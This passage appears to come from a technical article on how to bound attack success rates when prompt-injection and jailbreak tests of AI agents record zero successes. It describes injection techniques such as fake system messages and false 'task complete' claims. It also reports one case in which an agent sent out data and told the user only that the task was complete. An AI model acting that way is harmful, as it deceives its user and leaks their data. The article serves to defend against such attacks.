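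Wang and colleagues' zero for CaMeL, a defence that restricts what an agent can do with untrusted data, is doubtful in this way. No attack succeeded on either of the two benchmarks where CaMeL ran, but they note that limitations in delivering the payloads contributed to this result. On one of the benchmarks, the agent also completed none of its ordinary tasks.

### Checks before the run and records during it

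Shaw's corrected harness refuses to start if it finds any of these problems:

- The payload's address, such as a particular file or database column, doesn't exist in the scenario.
- The success condition names a tool or column that doesn't exist, so no attack could ever meet it.
- The payload is in a file, email or table that the user's task never requires the agent to read.
- The environment lacks something the agent needs to complete the user's task.

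The harness also saves a manifest for every run, listing the model, defence, software versions and exact suite. For each scenario it saves a trace containing the environment, every tool call with its arguments and result, any defence that blocked a call, the agent's final output and the verdict on each part of the success condition. The audited harness had saved only percentages, so nobody could have found its faults from the published results. With full traces, a tester can correct the scoring and recalculate the ASR without running the agent again.

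Wang and colleagues also run each task once without a payload but with the same defence. This baseline shows whether the agent can do the task at all, and whether it meets the attack's success condition without being attacked, which would create a false success. During the attacked run, their software checks that the altered text still has a valid format, since a payload that breaks a structured file might cause an error instead of reaching the model.

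### Correcting the bound for missed successes

Suppose that the judge catches a share s of real successes and raises no false alarms. Each attempt then produces a recorded success with probability s × p, and the probability that n independent attempts produce none is

(1 − s × p)^n.

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s ≈ 3/(n × s).

A judge that detects 80% of successful attacks weakens the test as much as losing a fifth of the attempts would. False alarms could only make a recorded zero less likely, so leaving them out makes the upper bound on the attack success rate cautious.

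| Judge's sensitivity | Equivalent number of attempts | Bound for 0 of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 720 | 0.415% |
| 80% | 576 | 0.52% |
| 50% | 360 | 0.83% |

For a large suite, a mediocre judge weakens a zero result less than undelivered payloads did in Shaw's example, but the two faults multiply. If only four attacks reach the system and the judge misses half of all successes, a system that falls to every attack still has a 6.25% chance (0.5^4) of recording no successes. That exceeds 5%, so the test can't rule out even a 100% success rate at 95% confidence.

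#### When the sensitivity is itself an estimate

Testers usually estimate s by having people label a sample of transcripts and measuring what fraction of the real successes the judge caught. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends a standard correction for the observed rate and an interval that reflects the limited size of both the test and the labelled sample. When the judge records no successes and raises no false alarms, the corrected rate is zero divided by s, which is still zero, so the judge's sensitivity affects only the upper bound of the interval.

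A simple way to include the uncertainty is to split the 5% risk of error equally between two bounds. The tester calculates a 97.5% upper bound on the rate of recorded successes and a 97.5% lower bound on s, then divides the first by the second. Both bounds hold at least 95% of the time, and when they do, so does the result. For 0 of 720, the 97.5% upper bound is 0.511%.

| Real successes in the labelled sample | Caught by the judge | Lower limit on s | Bound for 0 of 720 |
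|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 (85%) | 62% | 0.82% |
| 122 | 104 (85%) | 78% | 0.66% |
| Sensitivity known to be 85% | – | 85% | 0.49% |

Dividing the 5% causes part of the increase over the last row and makes the method somewhat conservative. If there are no false alarms, Lee and colleagues' interval has an upper limit of 0.80% for the smaller sample, so the two methods nearly agree.

The first two rows use real counts. *ATTCK-R* (2026) studied jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse). People labelled 279 samples and found 122 violations, of which the judge detected 104. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) describes a judge that classified whether a coding agent had noticed an attack, which is a different task from detecting successful attacks. People labelled 192 transcripts and found 20 in which the agent had noticed the attack, of which the judge identified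 17. The estimate of the judge's sensitivity depends only on those 20 transcripts.

### How often judges miss successes

Several recent audits found no missed successes. In *SynChain* (2026), people who couldn't see the judge's decisions reviewed 100 transcripts of attacks on computer-use agents. They disagreed with the judge four times, and each time the judge had recorded a success that wasn't real. The reported agreement statistics are consistent with either 32 or 64 real successes in the sample. If there were 32, the judge's sensitivity could still be as low as 91%. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) also reports that human reviewers overturned none of the judged failures they examined, and warns that this doesn't imply an error rate of zero.

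Vijayvargiya and colleagues found a much weaker judge. Two experts annotated a sample of 100 transcripts. Humans rated 71.7% of the runs unsafe, while GPT-4.1, now an old model, rated 35.9% unsafe. Even if every run it flagged was unsafe, it caught only half of the unsafe runs, the s = 0.5 case above. It often missed cases where the agent never agreed to an unsafe request in words but made the tool calls anyway.

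The choice of judge alone can produce a result of zero. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested DeepInception, an attack that hides a harmful request inside layers of fiction, with 50 requests on each of three models. A classifier trained on human preferences recorded 0 successes in 150 cases, for which the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2% on the success rate. A language model following detailed scoring instructions recorded 56 successes, or 37%. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong. Still, the 2% bound means little if another reasonable judge puts the same attack's success rate at 37%.

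Simple keyword rules tend to make the opposite error, counting failed attacks as successes. In the same study, a rule that counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success recorded 144 successes in 150 cases for attacks translated into less common languages, while the language model recorded four. Many of the answers that the rule counted as successes only translated the request back into English.

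### Why unusual successes are harder to catch

Testers need real successes to measure the judge's sensitivity. They have none against a system with a recorded zero, so they have to use successes against weaker systems, which may be easier to recognise. An attack that gets past a strong system may leave different evidence, perhaps by spreading the harm over several innocent-looking steps or by disguising the stolen data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that substituting one system's results for another's assumes the judge performs equally well on the outputs of different models.

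*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found evidence against that assumption. It compared judges with 6,642 human labels across several attacks and four open models, and found accuracy close to chance on a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses. One judge's accuracy on unmodified requests was 45% for one model's responses and up to 58% for another's. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The human labels covered only responses that an earlier judge had flagged as harmful, so the study mostly shows how judges handle difficult positives and can't show how many successful attacks the earlier judge missed.

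Fixed rules can also miss successful attacks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that four of five benchmarks it reviewed decide success mainly by matching strings in the environment or in function calls. Wang and colleagues note that exact matching can miss a leak if the agent paraphrases or reformats the secret. They use fixed rules where possible and a language model where success depends on meaning. Shaw's argument-level scoring has the same risk, because the tester must anticipate every form a successful call could take.

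Combining rules with a language model judge is more useful than adding similar judges. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' rules detected leaked documents and other changes that the language model judge had labelled safe, while the judge detected unsafe attempts that left no trace in the environment. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the agent, 15% of all tasks were labelled safe by the judge but harmful by the rules.

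### A checklist for a recorded zero

1. Confirm that every payload is where it should be and that the user's task leads the agent to it.
2. Perform each attacker's intended actions with a script, without using a model. If the environment blocks them or the judge doesn't record a success, no agent could have produced one.
3. Run every task without an attack and with the defences on. Repair scenarios that the agent can't complete or that already meet the success condition.
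4. Run the attacks and save the full traces, including errors and blocked calls.
5. Count the attempts in which the payload entered the system and the judge returned a verdict. Use that number as n.
6. Estimate the judge's sensitivity from hand-labelled successes in every attack family, and use the lower limit in the bound. A system known to be vulnerable can supply these successes.
7. Have a person read transcripts, starting with those most likely to contain a missed success:
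   - Near misses, such as a call to the attacker's tool with the wrong arguments. In *ANGLER* (2026), web agents engaged with 52.4% of malicious pop-ups, but only 17.1% of these attacks reached their goal, so partial compliance can be common.
   - Runs on which a rule and a language model disagree.
   - Runs with errors, time-outs or an apparent early breakdown. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' judge put 42.4% of the annotated runs in this last group, but humans put only 20.7% there.
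   - Runs from attack families, languages or output formats missing from the labelled sample.
   - A random sample of the remainder. Random reading alone is weak evidence: if a person reads 100 of 720 transcripts and finds no success, up to 19 could remain among the others at 95% confidence.
8. Read the tool calls as well as the agent's closing message. In the one successful attack on GPT-5.6 Terra that Shaw examined for disclosure, the agent sent out the data and told the user only that the task was complete.
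9. If a missed success turns up, correct the judge, rescore every trace and calculate the bound from the new count.

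## Counting independent attempts

Even if every payload reaches the agent and the judge misses no successful attack, ten runs of each of 72 scenarios can provide much less information than 720 independent attempts. An agent that ignores a hidden instruction on the first run will probably ignore the same instruction on the second. Paraphrases of one template rely on the same weakness, as do many attacks of one family, such as fake system messages, so they also tend to succeed or fail together.

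Statisticians call a group of related attempts a cluster. Treating attempts in a cluster as independent is a form of pseudoreplication, an error that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, warns against. If the ten runs of a scenario always end the same way, the test has 72 independent results, and the exact upper bound is 4.08% instead of 0.415%.

### What each bound refers to

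The two figures can be correct answers to different questions, though they are often presented as a careless and a careful answer to the same one.

| Quantity | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Average success rate per attempt on these 72 scenarios | 0.415% |
| Average success rate per attempt on all scenarios of this sort | 0.415% to 4.08% |
| Share of all such scenarios that fall within ten runs (ASR@10) | 4.08% |
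| Success rate per attempt in one particular scenario | 25.9% |

The bound in the top row holds even if some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, as long as no run influences another. For a given average success rate, 720 failed attacks are less likely when the rate varies across the 72 scenarios than when it is the same in all of them. The bound does not apply to scenarios outside those 72.

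Most readers care about scenarios that the testers didn't write, so the 72 scenarios must serve as a sample of a larger population. Ten runs of one scenario sample that population only once, which is why clustering matters here. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that whether a correction is needed depends on how the data were sampled, not just on whether results within a cluster are alike.

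The 4.08% upper bound on ASR@10 requires the scenarios to be independent of one another, but the runs within each scenario can be correlated to any degree. The bound also holds for the success rate per attempt, because that rate can't exceed the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten runs succeeds. However, the bound may be much higher than the true rate per attempt.

### The design effect

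The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). When successes are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second run of a scenario succeeds if the first did. At ρ = 0.5, an attack that has worked once works again about half the time.

Survey statisticians faced this problem long ago, because people in one household or village tend to give similar answers. Kish's correction, the design effect, is

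1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of attempts per cluster. It tells the analyst how many times larger the variance of the average is than it would be with independent attempts. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Kaur applies the formula to a benchmark with 25 prompts per template and a ρ of only 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the benchmark carries as much information as 29% of its prompts would if they were independent.

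For 72 scenarios of ten runs at ρ = 0.5:

1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5.
2. The effective sample size is 720/5.5, or about 131.
3. The upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/131), or about 2.3%.

Kaur calls this substitution a first-order heuristic. The exact bound depends on the probability that no attempt succeeds, and the variance alone doesn't determine that probability.

### The beta-binomial bound

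The beta-binomial model gives each scenario its own success rate and assumes that these rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The average rate is p = a/(a + b), and the correlation is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). Within a scenario, runs are independent once its rate is known. The probability that all m runs of one scenario fail is

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1).

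At ρ = 0.5, a + b equals 1, so a = p and b = 1 − p. For ten runs the product becomes

(1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3) … (1 − p/10).

Each factor is the chance that the next run fails if all earlier runs failed. The first run succeeds with probability p, but after nine failures the tenth succeeds with probability only p/10, because the failures are evidence that this scenario is hard.

The probability that all 72 scenarios produce no success is this product raised to the 72nd power. Setting it to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives, for small p,

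72 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) × p ≈ 3.

The sum in brackets is 2.93. The bound is therefore about 3/(72 × 2.93) = 3/211, or 1.4%.

#### Why the two methods differ

Both calculations use ρ = 0.5, but one treats the test as 131 independent attempts and the other as 211. They differ because correlated successes come in clumps, and each calculation averages the clump sizes differently. In this beta-binomial model, a scenario with any successes has an average of 3.4 in ten runs, and 720/3.4 is about 211. The design effect of 5.5, which gives 720/5.5, or about 131, is also an average clump size, but it weights each clump by its number of successes because large clumps add the most to the variance. A clump of nine successes affects the probability of seeing none no more than a clump of one does, so the design effect gives a bound that is too high when successes are rare.

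| ρ | Effective sample size | Design-effect bound | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.415% | 0.415% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.79% | 0.59% |
| 0.3 | 195 | 1.5% | 0.96% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 0.8 | 88 | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.08% | 4.08% |

The beta-binomial bound is lower partly because it assumes that success rates across scenarios follow a beta distribution. This distribution allows many scenarios with small but positive success rates, and ten runs have a fair chance of exposing some of them. Real suites may not fit this pattern. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) extends the beta model with a share of requests that no number of attempts will break, for instance because a filter always stops them. If attacks never work in most scenarios and work half the time in the rest, the correlation is again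 about 0.5, but the bound for 0 of 720 is about 2%, close to the design-effect figure. An analyst who has no evidence about the distribution's shape can use the design effect as a cautious approximation.

### Why a clean result can't reveal ρ

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) defines ρ as the variance in results between tasks (here, scenarios) divided by the sum of the between-task and within-task variances. When all 720 attempts fail, both variances are zero, so the formula gives 0/0 and ρ can't be estimated from these results.

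Clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for related questions, also fail when no attack succeeds. They adjust the usual error bar based on whether the scores in a cluster deviate from the average together. With zero successes, every score equals the average, so the adjusted error bar has zero width, just like the ordinary one.

The analyst can't estimate ρ from 720 failures alone, because very different systems could produce the same result. A success rate of 0.415% with unrelated runs, 1.4% with ρ = 0.5 (in the beta-binomial model) or 4.08% with identical runs would each give a 5% chance of 720 failures. The analyst therefore has to get ρ from outside the test or choose a bound that doesn't depend on it.

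#### Borrowing ρ from another system

The best source for estimating ρ is a system that some attacks in the same suite succeeded against. GPT-5.6 Sol would qualify, but the calculation requires the number of successes in each scenario, and Anthropic's announcement gives only overall rates. ρ would be close to zero if the 42 successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review were in 42 different scenarios, and close to one if they made up all the attempts in four scenarios and some of those in a fifth.

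Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports browser tests of 129 scenarios, each run ten times. Without added safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, and the successes fell in 11 scenarios. A beta-binomial model that reproduces both figures has a within-scenario correlation (ρ) of about 0.6. With auto mode, no attempts succeeded in the same scenarios. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 0.23%. Assuming the same correlation as in the tests without safeguards raises it to roughly 1%, and counting each scenario as one attempt raises it to 2.3%.

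The borrowed ρ is reliable only to the extent that the two tests are similar. In the coding test on the same card, attacks on the same model succeeded 0.56% of the time, with successes spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, which corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.03. Removing a safeguard can also change ρ, because an unprotected agent might fail consistently against a few crude attacks, while the protected one might fail only occasionally and unpredictably.

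#### Reporting a range

If no comparable system is available, the analyst can show how the bound changes with ρ, as in the table above. Published measurements suggest that the table should include high values. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents repeatedly on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77. Over that range, the beta-binomial bound for the Trajectory Labs result is between just under 1% and about 2.4%. Because the agents were answering questions rather than resisting attacks, these correlations suggest which values are plausible but don't provide an estimate for prompt injection.

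Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model for clustered questions that puts priors on both the average rate and the strength of the clustering, ρ. Half of the prior weight lies on values of ρ above 0.59. In their simulations, this model was the only method tested that reached the stated coverage across different sample sizes. For 72 scenarios with ten failed attempts each, their priors give a 95% bound of about 2.4%. That figure largely reflects the prior, because a result with no successes provides little information about ρ, so a report that uses it should state the prior.

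#### Counting scenarios

The remaining option is to count each scenario once, as a success if any of its runs succeeded. This gives 0 of 72 and a bound of 4.08%, without the need to justify a value of ρ. *GYROval* describes item-level analysis as the consensus across several fields. Counting by scenario is the best default for a published claim about new scenarios, and the report can also include a lower figure if it gives the source of its ρ.

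Counting scenarios can still overstate the number of independent attempts, because scenarios can be related too. If the 72 scenarios used only eight attack techniques, and each technique worked in either all of its scenarios or none, the test would have eight independent results and a bound of 31%.

### Choosing the trial unit

Counting independent trials requires first deciding what a trial is. The choice matters even when some attacks succeed. For example, the Claude 2 model card reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts, with five responses to each prompt, so a trial could be either a prompt or a response.

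Kaur calculates an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. The same calculation isn't possible for responses because the number of harmful ones is unknown. Each of the four prompts could have had between one and five harmful responses, so the observed rate per response is between 0.24% and 1.22%. The card mentions that about half of the sampled responses were affected in one of the four cases, which Kaur describes as intra-cluster correlation put into words. If no response had been harmful, the upper bound would have been 0.91% when counting prompts and 0.18% when counting responses treated as independent.

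#### Adaptive campaigns

In an adaptive campaign, the attacker studies each failure and revises the next attempt. An expert might send a hundred probes this way, trying new phrasings and building on partial successes. The probes are not independent, since each depends on the last, and their chance of success changes as the attacker learns. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial starts again with a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from the first.

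The 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 95% after one failed campaign and 25.9% after ten. Treating a hundred linked probes as independent attempts (n = 100) would give 3%. The larger figures bound the share of whole campaigns that succeed, which is a much more demanding standard than the share of single probes. Kaur's likelihood analysis also shows that one well-designed campaign can be worth thousands of fixed prompts, so the larger figures don't mean that adaptive testing is wasteful.

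Automated searches raise the same issue on a larger scale. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to resist prompt injection, then attacked them with TAP, a search in which one language model rewrites an injection and another scores how close it came to working. Each search allowed up to 250 attempts on one task pair, which combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. TAP failed on all 40 pairs against the hardened version of Llama 3.1 8B. Treating these searches as 10,000 independent attempts would give a bound of 0.03%, but the paper correctly reports the result as a share of 40, for which the bound is 7.2%. A different search method then succeeded on one of the same 40 pairs.

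The 7.2% also depends on how He and colleagues chose the pairs. They picked ones where simple attacks had already worked against another undefended model, so the sample represents known weak spots rather than agent tasks in general.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* shows how much the success rate per attempt can differ from the success rate per search. Its automated attacker, Shade, explores many unproductive paths by design, so most attempts fail even when the search as a whole succeeds. For cyberattacks, influence operations and indirect prompt injection, individual attempts rarely worked, but a persistent search could still find a successful attack in most scenarios.

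Trajectory Labs' test used attacks that had already been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, so it was not an adaptive campaign against the models in its results. But attacks from the same optimisation process may rely on the same few tricks, in which case the 72 scenarios would amount to fewer than 72 independent attempts.

### Large collections of the same attack

There is some evidence that automated red teaming produces this kind of repetition. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026), an article on the news site Help Net Security, describes an experiment from the paper by He and colleagues in which a larger collection of working attacks led to a weaker defence.

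He and colleagues compared two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. Each tool attacked two small models on 560 task pairs, and the researchers saved every injection that worked. They then trained each attacked model to resist these injections, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning (imitation of correct behaviour). They tested the hardened models against three attacks absent from training, on 40 task pairs from a different benchmark. The last two columns give the success rate of whichever of the three attacks worked best.

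| Model | Attack tool | Task pairs broken in training | Working injections | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |

PISmith found more working injections on both models, but its collection led to a weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. The only large gap is for Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning, at 19 of 40 task pairs against 11. The other three gaps are one or two task pairs each, so the pattern is weak evidence.

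In the explanation that He and colleagues propose, an attack generator that finds a working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, earns its reward by reusing it. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it in the text of the attacks. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their generator could satisfy the diversity measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words.

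To measure variety in technique, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as email addresses. They condensed the descriptions into a small set of recurring techniques and had another model grade, from 0 to 1, how well these explained unseen attacks. If a generator kept finding relevant techniques, its score should have risen as it produced more attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising or fell after roughly the first fifth of the run. A third generator, which earned extra reward for successful attacks that used new techniques, reached about 0.60. Training on its attacks gave the lowest attack success rate in all four settings.

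He and colleagues haven't checked the grading model against human labels, and they don't claim that repetition is the only cause of the weaker defences. The collections also differed in size and in how the tools sampled attacks. Still, the study gives testers a good reason to distrust a large number of generated attacks. If 7,132 injections are mostly rewordings of a few tricks, a new system that blocks those tricks will block nearly all of them. If none succeed, the rule of three will give an upper bound of 0.04% on the attack success rate.

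Two injections can share almost no words and still use the same technique, so removing near-duplicate wording isn't enough to fix the count. A tester can label each attack by technique, report the number of techniques alongside the number of attempts, and calculate a second bound with attacks clustered by technique.

### More scenarios or more runs

For a fixed number of attempts, spreading them over more scenarios lowers the upper bound on the success rate per attempt. The table shows five ways to divide 720 attempts among scenarios, all with zero successes.

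| Scenarios × runs | Bound per attempt at ρ = 0.5 (beta-binomial) | Bound on the share of scenarios that fall in the given runs |
|---|---|---|
| 720 × 1 | 0.415% | 0.415% |
| 360 × 2 | 0.55% | 0.83% |
| 144 × 5 | 0.91% | 2.1% |
| 72 × 10 | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| 36 × 20 | 2.3% | 8.0% |

With one run per scenario, the correlation between runs no longer affects the calculation. For ordinary benchmarks, Mustahsan and colleagues likewise advise adding runs only when no more tasks are available. In their example, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs on ten tasks.

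Each repeated run of a scenario adds less information than the one before. By the design-effect formula, the runs of one scenario can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent attempts, however many there are. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that when language models rated the same item ten times, the ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The beta-binomial model is less strict, but at ρ = 0.5, going from 10 to 100 runs in each of 72 scenarios still only lowers the bound from 1.4% to 0.8%. Spreading the same 7,200 runs over 720 scenarios would lower it to 0.14%.

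Repeated runs are worth their cost in three situations:

- **The claim is about persistent attackers.** A bound on the ASR@10 requires ten runs per scenario. Nguyen and colleagues note that the usual formula for extrapolating from one attempt to many, 1 − (1 − p)^k, need not hold when requests differ in difficulty. At an average rate of 1% per attempt, it predicts that 9.6% of scenarios will fall within ten runs, but at ρ = 0.5 the beta-binomial model predicts 2.9%.
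- **The tester needs to estimate ρ.** A weaker system run several times through the same scenarios can supply the estimate.
- **New scenarios are expensive.** Each one needs a working environment, a user task and a scoring rule, while another run may cost only computing time.

For the last case, suppose that building a scenario costs as much as c runs. Minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives a best number of runs per scenario of

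√(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

If adding a scenario costs as much as 25 runs, the best number of runs per scenario is 5 at ρ = 0.5 and 15 at ρ = 0.1. If the agent always chooses its most likely output and the environment never changes, repeats are identical, so one run per scenario is enough. The formula also assumes that each new scenario is independent of the existing ones, so a new attack technique is a better use of the money than another setting for an old one.

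## Choosing how many attacks to run

A tester who knows what claim a test should support can use the exact bound in reverse. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole number, or roughly 3/p.

| Claim: success rate below | Attempts without a success, 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
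| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Claiming a success-rate limit ten times lower takes ten times as many attempts, but raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. The table counts independent attempts, so if attempts are clustered, the effective sample size must reach these numbers. A judge that misses some successful attacks also raises the number needed. If it catches 80% of them, the 1% claim takes 373 attempts instead of 299.

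Showing that one system is safer than another takes far more attempts. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 attempts on each of two models for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the attack success rate from 1% to 0.5%.

### When a good system fails the test

These numbers limit the chance of accepting a bad system, but a tester can also reject a good one. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, uses the traditional names for these errors, consumer's risk for the first and producer's risk for the second.

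Suppose a developer wants to claim a success rate below 1%, and the true rate is 0.2%. The probability that all 299 attempts fail is 0.998^299, or 55%, so the system would fail the test 45% of the time even though the claim is true. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a true rate of about 0.017%, roughly 1/58 of the claimed limit.

A larger test that allows a few successful attacks reduces this risk. A system with a true attack success rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing under any plan in the next table.

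| Successes allowed | Attempts needed to claim a rate below 1% | Chance that a system with a rate of 0.2% fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 45% |
| 1 | 473 | 24% |
| 2 | 628 | 13% |
| 3 | 773 | 7% |

Requiring zero successes supports the claim with the fewest attempts, but it is also the plan most likely to fail a system for which the claim is true. The tester has to choose a row of the table before starting. Someone who plans 299 attempts but extends the test to 473 after seeing one success gives a system with a 1% attack success rate a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%.

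A test that permits three successful attacks can still support the statistical claim, but if one of those attacks leaks a customer's data, the developer will want to fix the flaw anyway.

### Stopping, restarting and fixing

Many testers stop as soon as an attack works. This doesn't change the bound when no attack succeeds, because a tester who would have stopped at the first success is just as likely to reach 299 attempts without a success as one who would have carried on.

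The stopping rule matters once an attack succeeds. If a tester stops at the first success, on attempt 301, the 300 earlier failures give a valid upper bound of 0.99%. A tester who had planned exactly 301 attempts and saw one success would get an upper bound of about 1.6%. Each bound is correct for its own plan, which is a good reason to write the plan down before testing.

Discarding runs that contain a successful attack makes the result misleading. If the true rate is 1%, a tester who starts again after every success needs about 1,900 attempts on average to get 299 failures in a row. The last 299 attempts seem to support a rate below 1%, but the full record contains about 19 successes.

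A developer who repairs the system after a successful attack can legitimately restart the count, because the repaired system is a new one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on the damage it might do. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except by running the program for a long time without a failure.

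Repairing a classifier can make it miss attacks it used to catch, as happened during auto mode's development. Apollo Research gave Anthropic attacks that had got past the classifier, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Counting attacks blocked by the earlier version towards the new version's record would have hidden that loss.

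### Testing several kinds of harm

A suite that covers ten categories of harm needs ten upper bounds on the attack success rate, one per category. For 95% confidence that all ten hold, each must be a 99.5% bound, which is about 5.3/n for n attempts in that category with no successes. Claiming a rate below 1% in every category therefore takes 528 attempts in each, or 5,280 in all.

Pooling the categories gives a much lower upper bound, but it applies only to the average success rate across categories. If 720 attempts are spread evenly over ten categories and none succeeds, the pooled bound is 0.415%, while the rate in any one category could be as high as 7.1%. A system with a 3% attack success rate in one category and no weakness in the other nine would show no successful attacks in this test 11% of the time.

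More categories also make a good system more likely to fail a test that requires zero successes. If the true rate is 0.1% in every category, a tenth of the claimed 1%, the chance that all 5,280 attacks fail is only 0.5%. A developer who requires zero successes across a large suite will reject nearly every system of this quality, or be tempted to discard the runs in which an attack succeeded.

### The likelihood ratio of a zero

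The upper bound shows which rates are hard to reconcile with the data. Kaur addresses a different question, which is how far a zero should change someone's belief that a system is unsafe. The calculation compares two hypotheses: that attacks succeed at an unsafe rate p₁, or at a lower, acceptable rate p₀. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. For n independent failed attempts, it is

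[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^n.

The odds that the system is unsafe after the test equal the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 1/10 divides them by ten.

Kaur's main example is AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark with 520 prompts. If the unsafe rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is half that, an unsafe system has a 59.4% chance of getting through all 520 prompts without a harmful response, and an acceptable one has a 77.1% chance. The ratio of these chances is 0.77, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the system was unsafe should lower that to 44%. For the same result, the exact upper bound on the rate of harmful responses is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

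With an unsafe rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, the same 520 clean responses give a ratio of 0.07 and bring the 50% down to 7%. The difference comes from the number of successes that each hypothesis predicts. When the rates are small, the ratio is approximately

e^(−n(p₁ − p₀)).

A result of zero successes becomes less informative as the harm becomes rarer, because the exponent in the likelihood ratio is the difference between the numbers of successes expected under the two hypotheses. With success rates of 1% and 0.5%, the expected numbers in 520 attempts are 5.2 and 2.6, so seeing none is much more surprising under the first hypothesis. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, they are 0.52 and 0.26, a difference too small to show clearly in any result. If both rates fall by another factor of ten, the likelihood ratio rises to 0.97.

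#### How many attempts a given ratio takes

To reach a chosen likelihood ratio τ, the tester needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)],

or approximately −ln τ/(p₁ − p₀). The table gives Kaur's results when the acceptable rate is half the unsafe one.

| Likelihood ratio | Unsafe rate 1% | Unsafe rate 0.1% | Unsafe rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 1/10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
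| 1/100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The choice of τ can come from the costs of the two possible errors. If deploying an unsafe system costs L times as much as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, deployment is the cheaper choice on average once the odds that the system is unsafe have fallen to 1/L. Starting from prior odds O, the test must therefore reach

τ = 1/(L × O).

Kaur's example is a regulator who considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds. This regulator needs a ratio of 1/100, which takes 915 attempts if the unsafe rate is 1%.

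The prior odds matter as much as the costs. If the same regulator began with a 10% probability that the system was unsafe, 478 attempts would be enough. At prior odds of 1 to 100, the formula requires no test. A developer and a regulator who agree about the data and the costs can therefore still disagree about whether the test was large enough if their prior odds differ.

#### A zero compared with a single success

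Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. For evidence of safety, a clean result from the largest test the budget allows sets this ceiling. Rescoring or combining the same recorded results can't raise it, but using a judge that also counts borderline responses can, because that changes both success rates.

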